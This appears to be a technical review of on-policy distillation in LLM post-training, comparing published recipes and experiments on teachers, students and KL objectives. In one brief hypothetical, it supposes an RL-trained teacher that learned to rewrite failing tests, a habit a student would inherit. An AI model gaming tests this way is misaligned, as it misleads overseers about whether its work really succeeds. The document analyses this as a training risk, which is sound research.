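Developers of released models use on-policy distillation to give small models the abilities of large ones, to merge several specialised models into one, and to restore abilities that later training has damaged. Depending on the use, the teacher may be a larger model, a model with the same origin as the student, or an earlier version of the student.

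### From large models to small ones

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages of post-training. The first was SFT on long worked solutions, and the second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third was more SFT, which added a mode that answers without long reasoning. The fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, scored by rules, a language model judge, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

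Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped these stages. Each began with off-policy distillation, which here means SFT on answers from larger models, with and without long reasoning. During the on-policy distillation that followed, the student wrote its own answers, and training matched its logits to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B to minimise "the KL divergence". The report doesn't state the direction of the divergence, which affects how certain a student becomes when it is too small to match its teacher.

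Alibaba's team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used only maths and coding prompts:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
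| then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computation. The 1,800 hours almost certainly don't include the teacher's training, though, because the teacher is a much larger model that had been through two stages of reinforcement learning. So the method takes little computation once a good teacher exists, and Alibaba could spread the computation used to train its teachers over six students.

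The student still scored below its teacher on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation closed 73% of the remaining gap if the teacher in this run was Qwen3-32B, which scores 81.4, or 63% if it was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scores 85.7.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also credits distillation with widening the range of problems the student can solve. It cites pass@64, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0 to 93.3 on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one more problem solved.

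By the time on-policy distillation begins, a small Qwen3 model has already learned from larger models' text. Its distance from the checkpoint where on-policy distillation starts therefore doesn't include what it learned from those models during SFT. This also affects research, because many experiments use the released small Qwen3 models as their "base". Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as students in their large-to-small experiments. Both were trained with the recipe above, so a student that stays close to its base in such an experiment stays close to a model that already imitates a larger one.

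### Merging specialists

Broad training can weaken a model's specialized skills. Over the last two stages of post-training, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. Its developers accepted these losses in exchange for versatility. Xiaomi calls such trade-offs a "see-saw" in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026), and avoids them by training specialist models separately and then merging them.

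After a general SFT stage for the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for areas such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, which Xiaomi calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student answers prompts from all these areas, and the teacher for each prompt's area scores every token of the answer. The loss is the reverse KL to that teacher.

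Giving each prompt a single teacher avoids averaging the teachers' conflicting habits, but it matters which teacher each prompt goes to. A request for harmful code could go to the coding teacher or the safety teacher. If it goes to the coding teacher, the student learns to answer it like a model that had no separate safety training after the SFT stage.

By default, Xiaomi adds a task reward to the teacher's signal, with a weight α. Leaving aside the rescaling of rewards and the per-token approximation, the objective is

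α · average reward − KL(student || teacher),

and its optimum is teacher(y) · exp(α · reward(y)) / Z. This is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reference model and β = 1/α. The student can therefore move further than the teacher in the direction of the reward. If the teacher solves a problem 65% of the time and α is 1, the optimal student solves it 83% of the time.

The results show the student overtaking several of its teachers. The last column is the student's gain as a share of the gap between its starting score and the best teacher's:

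| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 | 88% |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 | 119% |
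| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 | 32% |

Some of the shares above 100% may be noise, since several of the gaps are small, and some may come from the task reward. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the teachers. The share is low for web search, the only case where the best teacher came from SFT. This fits the earlier observation that students come closest to teachers trained with reinforcement learning from the students' own checkpoint. But one benchmark is weak evidence, and long web searches may be harder to learn.

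The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists the student itself as the best teacher on five other benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, chat and creative writing, and gives its score from before distillation. If Xiaomi used a frozen copy of that checkpoint as the teacher for such prompts, the loss on them was KL(student || starting checkpoint), the same as the old penalty towards the reference model. This loss is zero when training starts, and afterwards it only resists changes that spill over from training in other areas. Scores on four of these benchmarks rose or stayed within a point of their starting values, but creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Either the anchor was too weak to prevent this fall, or the creative writing prompts had no such anchor.

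Xiaomi also suggests repeating the cycle by putting the merged student back through specialised reinforcement learning to produce the next set of teachers. This would move the anchor in every round, much as some recipes periodically replace the reference model. A student could then stay close to its teachers in each round but drift far from the original model over several rounds.

DeepSeek made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models, of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their post-training largely follows that of the previous version, but on-policy distillation entirely replaces a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. More than ten specialists serve as teachers. DeepSeek trained each one with SFT on data from its own domain, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning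 by varying the length penalty. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model in training scored answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved both its judging and its answers.

The printed loss is a weighted sum over all the teachers,

Σ w_i · KL(student || teacher i).

If DeepSeek applied this sum in full to every prompt, the student would learn very little from each specialist, because its optimum would be the weighted geometric mean of the teachers. For example, if there were ten equally weighted teachers with the same base model, and only the maths specialist differed from that model on a maths prompt, the other nine would act as copies of the base model. The result would be the same as distilling from the maths specialist alone with a reward scaling factor λ of 0.1. If the specialist's training had raised the probability of an answer from 20% to 65%, the student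 would give that answer a probability of 23%.

DeepSeek probably didn't do this. According to the accompanying text, the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, and the training system sorts samples by teacher. With one teacher per prompt, λ is 1 and the shift is undiluted. But the calculation shows that two merging recipes with the same teachers can differ greatly in how much they pull the student back to the common base, and readers may not be able to tell from a formula alone which recipe a developer used.

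DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, because it found that estimates from the sampled token alone were noisy and often made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities per token for every teacher would take too much memory, so the system saves the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities as needed.

### Variations in later models

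Merging specialists has since become common. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that Nvidia used multi-teacher distillation for the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. Several other recipes from the second half of 2026 change details that affect what the student learns from its teachers.

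One of the later models is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) emphasises reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the technical report (*Kimi K3*) describe nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level, which Moonshot merged by on-policy distillation. A summary by arxiviq (*Kimi K3*) adds that Moonshot clips the teacher-based reward for each token. If the student gives a token probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the unclipped reward is −8.3, and a limit of 2 would reduce it to −2. Clipping makes training steadier but weakens the teacher's influence where the two models disagree most. Neither account covers the student's starting checkpoint or any KL penalty towards a reference model.

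*Motif 3* (2026) describes the clearest case of a student with no anchor except its teachers. The student starts from the general SFT model and learns from seven specialists, each in its own domain. The developers turned off the task rewards and state that they also omitted the KL term for the reference policy. They used only the teacher's log-probability for the sampled token, although their system could have compared full distributions.

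OvisOCR3, a document-reading model, merges several teachers into a smaller student. According to the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), each teacher started from Qwen3.5-4B and had SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain, while the student has only 0.8 billion parameters. The report compares sampled-token training with a version that matches the two models' relative probabilities over the student's k most likely tokens. The top-k version did better overall, which adds to the mixed evidence on which method is better. The top-k loss does not directly push the student towards tokens outside its own top k, even if they are very likely under the teacher.

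*Micius-Flash* (2026) instead uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and lumps all others together as one. Its student learns from four specialist teachers by forward KL over this list. The student still writes the text, so this is on-policy distillation, but it should pick up new behaviour from its teacher more readily with forward KL than with reverse KL. The loss does not constrain how the student divides the remaining probability among the lumped tokens.

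### Restoring lost abilities

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI post-trains GLM-5 with SFT, followed by stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use. Each stage can damage what the model learned in earlier ones. The last stage, which *GLM-5* (2026) calls on-policy cross-stage distillation, uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. Each teacher supervises the student on prompts from the stage that produced it.

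The update is the same one Thinking Machines uses. Zhipu sampled 32 answers per problem in the reasoning stage to compare them with one another, but distillation needs only one because the teacher provides the comparison.

The teachers here may well be closer to the base model than the student is. The SFT checkpoint comes before all the reinforcement learning, so a student that matches it on some prompts probably moves back towards the pretrained model on those prompts. On-policy distillation works rather like the old penalty, except that the anchor changes with the prompt. It also undoes good changes along with bad ones. On reasoning prompts, the target is a checkpoint from before the training for general use, so the objective pulls the student away from any improvement in style that training brought to those answers. The description of this stage has no scores from before and after it,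 so the size of the recovery is unclear.

### Teachers, starting points and remaining penalties

This table compares the four systems whose teachers and pipelines this report has covered in the most detail. "Apparently" marks an inference from the order of the training stages.

| Student | Teachers | Student's starting checkpoint | Same base model? | KL penalty in the teachers' reinforcement learning | KL penalty to a reference model in distillation |
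|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 models | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | A smaller pretrained model after SFT on larger models' answers | No | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists, and the student's own earlier checkpoint | Apparently the general SFT model | Apparently yes | Objective not given | No separate term |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Not named | Apparently the same pretrained model, but separate SFT | Not stated | None in the printed loss |
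| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from its own earlier stages | Apparently the end of general reinforcement learning | Yes | Removed for reasoning; none in the printed agentic objective | None in the printed loss |

Some of the gaps in the table concern the teachers. The original form of GRPO includes a KL penalty, so if a report names GRPO but omits the objective, readers can't tell whether the penalty was used. DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings close to those of its earlier papers. A passage in *DeepSeek-V4* on low-precision weights also mentions "teacher and reference models", which suggests that some part of post-training still used a reference model, perhaps for a penalty. Zhipu says it removed the KL term from the reasoning stage to make improvement faster.

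When teacher and student share a base model, any systematic pull from the teacher comes from the teacher's further training. This is true of GLM-5 and probably of the MiMo-V2-Flash teachers trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4's specialists apparently share a pretrained model, but each had its own SFT before reinforcement learning, so a student that matches them also picks up the effects of that SFT. In the small Qwen3 models and OvisOCR3, on-policy distillation also pulls the student towards the teacher's base model.

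A teacher trained without a KL penalty may have moved far from its starting point. The argument that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the answers applies to only part of this training, because Qwen3's flagships, DeepSeek-V4's specialists and GLM-5 were all trained partly on model-based scores. None of the four reports gives the KL divergence between a teacher and its starting point in its account of post-training. Benchmark scores are therefore the main public evidence of how far these teachers moved, but the size of a gain in score need not match the size of the shift.

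## The view that the student takes over the teacher's shift

The loss is zero only when the student matches the teacher, and it has no term for the student's base model. The most direct reading is therefore that the student learns whatever changes reinforcement learning made to the teacher, including unintended ones. If the teacher had learned both to prove theorems and to rewrite failing tests, the student would learn to do both.

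Training also stops changing the student once it matches the teacher. The reward is then zero for every sampled token, not just on average, so even a noisy estimate of the gradient is zero. Training therefore doesn't push the student past the teacher or back towards its base.

The argument is strongest when the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own base model. The student has the same architecture, so it has the capacity to match the teacher, and it already occasionally samples most of what the teacher does. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu et al.) compared the two models' log-probabilities for the student's tokens at steps 0, 40 and 80 of a distillation run with such a teacher. The values stayed closely correlated throughout, so the student kept to text that was also likely under the teacher.

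Thinking Machines suggests that the copying should also be fast, because reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for strategies that earn a reward, while a student can skip the intermediate strategies and learn only the final one.

### Distilling a teacher back into its own base model

Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-8B-Base, a purely pretrained model. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on DeepMath, a collection of maths problems, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It then used the trained model as the teacher and distilled it back into Qwen3-8B-Base. The reverse KL fell to near zero and the student recovered the teacher's AIME 2024 score in under 10 gradient steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation,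 since it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

The single-problem run mentioned earlier repeated this experiment, and perhaps shows more about what passes to the student. All 5,120 of the student's answers were to one question about a limit, yet the student matched the teacher on AIME. One problem can't contain the solutions to a whole competition, so much of this teacher's shift must have been a general way of working that shows up on almost any maths problem.

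However, Thinking Machines measures the reverse KL per token, and a per-token value near zero can still add up to several nats over a long answer. It also doesn't report how far the teacher had moved from its base. After only 70 steps of LoRA training, the teacher may not have moved far.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with teachers that had trained for longer. Their starting checkpoint was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which had already had post-training. They made a maths teacher from it with 57,000 difficult problems and a coding teacher with 25,000 programming tasks, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or a program that passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. Then they distilled each teacher back into the starting checkpoint for 50 steps. They later repeated the exercise with teachers trained for 1,200 steps. These are the average scores on four maths competitions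 and three coding benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths, 1,200-step teacher | Coding, 1,200-step teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |

With plain on-policy distillation (λ = 1), the student finished within half a point of its teacher in all four cases. In the experiments with the original teachers, its answers were also about as long as the teacher's. The student did not fall further behind when its teacher had received more reinforcement learning. A student that learned from the maths and coding teachers together came close to both, scoring 46.4 in maths and 60.6 in coding.

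Accuracy and length are only two features of behaviour, and two models could agree on both and still differ in other ways. But the results at other values of λ make a coincidence unlikely. With λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, both accuracy and length lay between those of the starting checkpoint and the teacher, and both rose steadily with λ. That is what one would expect if the ratio of the teacher's probabilities to the base model's carried the whole of what reinforcement learning had done. (The step counts make the copying look somewhat cheaper than it was, because distillation used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning.)

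### Going past the teacher

The extra gain at λ = 1.25 suggests that the student can move further in the direction of the teacher's shift than the teacher did. To check whether the teacher had simply stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues gave the maths teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average only to 46.9, against the student's 48.0. After 1,200 steps, the teacher scored 51.9. Extrapolating from that stronger teacher added only 0.3 points in maths, though it added 1.2 in coding. Extrapolation may therefore partly substitute for further reinforcement learning.

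At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance fell. Yang and colleagues think the student was exploiting the ratio itself by favouring tokens that the teacher happens to give far more probability than its base model does. Answers also grew longer as λ rose, possibly because this kind of reward is biased towards length.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, did not reproduce the gain. They tested four pairs, each made up of a base model from the Qwen, Llama or Phi family and a teacher trained from it by reinforcement learning. Students trained with λ above 1 performed worse than the teacher on every pair. The method even made the student worse when the teacher was close to its base.

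They attribute this to noise in the gradient estimate. When the student is close to the teacher, the gap between them is near zero for every token, but the extra term in the loss when λ is above 1 still varies from token to token. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the objective's optimum lies beyond the teacher. There, the variation in the gap and in the extra term cancels exactly, so every token in a given context has the same loss. Noise could still prevent a run from reaching that optimum. Length of training may matter too, since Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and Yang and colleagues had found that going well past 50 could hurt generalisation.

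Li and colleagues propose to extrapolate the model's hidden states instead, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer before it produces probabilities. The student learns to reproduce

teacher's state + (λ − 1) · (teacher's state − base model's state)

at every layer. This was the only method in their comparison whose average score approached or exceeded the teacher's on every pair.

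They also found that about 80% of the squared size of the change in the last hidden state lay in 512 directions that the output layer transmits only weakly. Those directions accounted for only 30% of the change in the logits. In ordinary distillation, a student that learns from output probabilities alone could therefore match the teacher's behaviour without reproducing much of the internal change. The claim that students take over the teacher's shift is best read as applying to behaviour on the prompts in question.

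### Moving the shift to a larger student

If the shift is separate from the teacher, it should be possible to detach it and apply it to another model. Two groups did this in July 2026. Each used the ratio between a small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning to train a larger student.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, maximise an objective that one can write as

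λ · average of log( teacher / teacher's base ) − KL(student || student's base).

The optimum is the student's base model, reweighted by the shift of the small teacher:

student's base · ( teacher / teacher's base )^λ / Z.

Plain on-policy distillation pulls the student towards the small model's pretraining, but this method does not. The program adjusts λ between 0.4 and 2 during training and applies the ratio only to the student's most likely tokens at each position. Feng and colleagues mostly trained on answers cut off at 2,000 tokens, yet the students moved in the direction of the shift across answers of about 16,000 tokens.

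Their main source for the shift was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, together with JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 the small model had gone from 28.5 to 51.3. Its shift improved three other models:

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 |
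| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 |

Two of these students were already better than the small teacher before training. For one of them, R1-Distill-7B, Feng and colleagues also tried plain on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B, and its score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the teacher's own 51.3. This is some of the clearest evidence that plain on-policy distillation brings a student to its teacher's level even when that makes the student worse. When the same student learned the teacher's shift instead of its whole policy, its score rose by more than six points.

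The two Qwen3 students improved without coming to resemble the small teacher much. Feng and colleagues tracked how many of the student's roughly 16 most likely tokens were also among the teacher's, and this overlap stayed low. A second pair of small models, from different developers, gave similar gains, with Qwen3-1.7B reaching 59.0 and R1-Distill-7B rising from 56.3 to 61.2.

On its own, the detached shift gives the student no stopping point, a weakness the teacher's whole policy doesn't have. The student can keep raising the ratio by moving into text that is unlikely under both small models, where the ratio is mostly noise. Feng and colleagues therefore need a penalty for leaving the student's base, and they found that the best weight for it differs from pair to pair. When they trained on answers of 6,000 tokens, the student moved further along the shift but scored worse.

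*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial teacher instead. At each position, it adds a multiple of the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model's logits to the logits of the student's base model. The student then learns from this combination by ordinary reverse KL. At each token, the target has the same form as Feng and colleagues' optimum.

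For the small pair they used the 4-billion-parameter models that Yang and colleagues had trained, and the student was Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. The student initially averaged 17.0 on the four maths benchmarks. Plain on-policy distillation from the small teacher raised this to 46.5, slightly below the teacher's own 48.8, and distillation from the artificial teacher raised it to 51.8. Reinforcement learning had improved the small model by 33.9 points, and distilling that shift improved the larger one by a similar 34.8. The gains in coding were smaller. Distillation from the artificial teacher raised the student from 57.6 to 60.9, compared with 58.7 for plain distillation and 61.5 for the small teacher itself.

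Part of this benefit might come from contrasting any better model with a worse one. Yu and colleagues tested this with two untouched models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The difference between the models raised the student's maths average by 6 points to 23.0, so most of the 34.8 points must have come from what reinforcement learning had changed.

### What the student copies

A teacher could help a student by knowing the answers to the training problems, or by showing a better way to work on any problem. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, separated these in October 2026. They took two small students and gave each a choice of two teachers. One teacher had been through further reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger model made with the same recipe as the student. From a large set of maths problems they picked 7,000 that both teachers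 got wrong and 7,000 that both got right, and ran distillation on each set. The table gives the change in the student's average score over six other maths benchmarks:

| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers got wrong | Trained on problems both got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (further reinforcement learning) | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B (same recipe) | 0.0 | −0.6 |
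| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (further reinforcement learning) | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B (same recipe) | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Whether the teacher could solve the training problems made almost no difference. Teachers had only one attempt at each problem, so they would probably have solved some of the "wrong" ones on another try. Even so, the students can't have been learning mainly from correct solutions. They were learning how the teacher continues a piece of reasoning, which is much the same whether or not the reasoning reaches the right answer. Removing the problems a teacher fails on therefore won't remove the teacher's habits from the training signal.

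Further runs in the same paper come close to isolating the shift. When the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B was Qwen3-4B before its maths reinforcement learning, the student gained 0.5 points. With the same model after reinforcement learning, it gained 15.3. The two teachers have the same size and pretraining, so the shift accounts for nearly all of the difference. (The earlier version was also a much weaker mathematician, so it had less to pass on.)

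Yang, Tang and colleagues also examine which features of the teacher's reasoning matter. One is which tokens the teacher gives high probability. Another is where in an answer the teacher is uncertain, since the reasoning could branch there. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. In successful runs, the student's entropy came to rise and fall at the same positions as the teacher's.

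To check that this was a cause of the improvement, they built an artificial teacher from the student, R1-Distill-1.5B. At every position they sharpened or flattened its probabilities until the entropy matched that of JustRL-1.5B, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Without this adjustment, the teacher would have been identical to the student, which would have learned nothing. The student gained 2.2 points in 100 steps from the artificial teacher, compared with 4.8 from JustRL-1.5B. So a good part of what it learned from JustRL-1.5B was where to spread probability over several tokens. The experiments cover only maths and students of under 2 billion parameters.

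Yu and colleagues report a compatible result. Among the tokens whose probability reinforcement learning increased by the largest factor, 15.7% belonged to planning steps, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Calculation steps accounted for 24.0% of these tokens, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. The shift seems to have changed how the model organises a solution more than how it does the individual steps.

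The results for the larger teachers in the table are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. R1-Distill-7B is better at maths than R1-Distill-1.5B, and the loss is zero only if the student matches it, yet the student did not improve at all. The small model may lack the capacity to do what the larger one does. Whatever the reason, training a student to match a better teacher does not guarantee that the student's scores will improve.

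A different base model can also block a shift that would otherwise transfer. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, of the teachers tried on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO performed best itself but was the least effective at teaching. It was a significantly worse teacher than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart. That student had only been pretrained, whereas the Qwen3-1.7B that gained 15.3 points from a 4-billion-parameter teacher had already learned from larger Qwen3 models, which probably made that teacher's text more familiar to it.

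### Skills without facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, look for things that a student fails to take over even from a teacher with the same architecture and starting point. To separate knowledge from reasoning, which natural questions tend to mix, they invented a form of arithmetic. Each "fact" is a table of 100 random entries that gives the digit produced by combining any two digits. Since the entries follow no rule, a model can only memorise them. A "skill" is the ability to carry out a calculation whose operations form a branching tree, which requires keeping the result of one branch while working out the other.

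The students first learned 20 tables and how to apply them in a simple chain. Starting from that checkpoint, Tang and Yang trained one teacher on five additional tables and another on branching trees, using SFT. They then distilled each teacher into the original student, with reverse KL on the student's own rollouts. Averaged over four models, the results were very different for the two teachers:

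| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student before any new teaching (control) | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching trees | New tree structures, familiar tables | 0.72% | 79.10% |
| Five additional tables | Single steps with those tables | 0.03% | 13.12% |

Each control student was distilled from a frozen copy of itself. The teachers scored close to 100% on what they had learned. With the skill, the reverse KL fell towards zero and over 95% of the student's training rollouts became correct, as the view predicts. With the facts, the reverse KL levelled off above zero. The remaining gap was concentrated at the digits that depended on a new table, where the teacher was confident and the student was still guessing.

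Forward KL largely fixed this. It raised accuracy on the new tables from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made little difference. Tang and Yang offer the explanation given earlier for rare tokens, that reverse KL hardly raises a token's probability when that probability is negligible in the student.

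That fits a student that is confidently wrong, but not one that guesses evenly among ten digits, giving the right one a 10% probability. If the teacher gives each wrong digit a probability of one in ten thousand, the push on the right digit's logit for the evenly guessing student is about 0.8 under reverse KL and 0.9 under forward KL. Perhaps the students settle on a wrong digit early in training, and the push then becomes tiny.

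The pattern also appeared with real questions. A teacher that had memorised the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 scored 84.55% on them. The student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64% after it learned from this teacher on the same questions. A teacher trained on competition maths raised the student's score on new problems from 17.41% to 23.88%, though this closed only about a quarter of the gap to the teacher's 43.78%.

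These teachers had learned from fixed examples, which can introduce facts that the model would never have written. Reinforcement learning seldom does that, because it too trains only on what the model already samples. So the failure with facts may be weak evidence about teachers trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own base. It matters more when a teacher has had SFT on new material before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-V4's specialists had. The student may then learn the teacher's reasoning habits without learning the new facts.

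In nearly all the experiments where students matched their teachers, the students were tested on prompts similar to their training prompts, or on the same ones. Thinking Machines reports the reverse KL on training prompts, and the benchmark scores are for maths after training on maths, or for coding after training on coding. These results show that a student can take over a teacher's shift on the kind of prompt it was trained on, but how its answers to other prompts change has to be measured separately.

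## The view that training on its own samples keeps the student near its starting point

A student can match its teacher on maths problems and still answer other prompts much as it did before. Researchers who expect this point out that the student trains only on text it already generates. Training then mostly moves probability among behaviours it already had, so it should learn from the teacher little beyond what the task requires. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own samples.

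### The nearest policy that solves the task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, start from the fact that many different policies can solve the same task. Suppose a coding model passes a problem's tests with a loop 15% of the time and with recursion 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If we sample from the model and keep only the answers that pass, 75% use a loop and 25% use recursion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution has the smallest KL(policy || base) of any policy that always succeeds. In this example, that KL is log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. SFT on a textbook containing only recursive solutions would pull the model towards a policy 3.0 nats from the base, which would pass the tests no more often than the filtered one.

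The paper then describes reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 as repeatedly keeping the model's current answers that earn a 1 and fitting the model to them. If each fit is nearly complete and the set of policies the model can represent has a suitable shape, the process converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one, without any KL penalty. The paper acknowledges that this set generally doesn't have that shape for neural networks.

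Ordinary gradient steps also favour outcomes that are already common. In the coding example, small steps on the raw scores of the three outcomes would bring the model to a 99% success rate, with a loop in about 97% of its solutions. The model would then be 1.7 nats from its starting point, compared with a minimum of 1.5 for that success rate. The result is therefore only roughly right for such steps, but the model still ends up much closer to its starting point than it would after training on the textbook.

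The nearest successful policy may still be far from the base model. The distance is log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate, or 4.6 nats when p is 1%.

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They used SFT and GRPO on each task, with no KL penalty in GRPO, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Across dozens of models with different settings, GRPO improved the new skill while the general scores barely changed. SFT lowered those scores, most sharply after maths training.

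Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so the researchers also built a small version of the problem. A three-layer network learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to tell even from odd handwritten digits, with any even digit accepted as the label for an image of an even digit. It then trained further on the digits alone. Across about 500 runs per method, KL(base || trained) on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothes, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of weight change had an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

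The same network shows that a model can stay close to its starting point without training on its own samples. SFT on labels from the closest correct distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. Forgetting depended on the distribution the model reached by the end of training. For distillation, this suggests that a student will stay near its starting point if its teacher is nearby, regardless of which model generates the text, and will move far away if it fully matches a distant teacher.

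The link between KL and forgetting may also be looser than the small network suggests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound that, like that of Khan and colleagues, depends on the KL in contexts from the old task, not the new one. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model drifted further from its base under reinforcement learning than under SFT, yet forgot less. However, their reinforcement learning continued from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points.

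### Why the samples have to be fresh

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on models from two families. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, including two safety datasets. A negative loss is an improvement.

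| Model | Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
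| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but the penalty doesn't explain the difference. Without it, the balance of gain and loss was about the same, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

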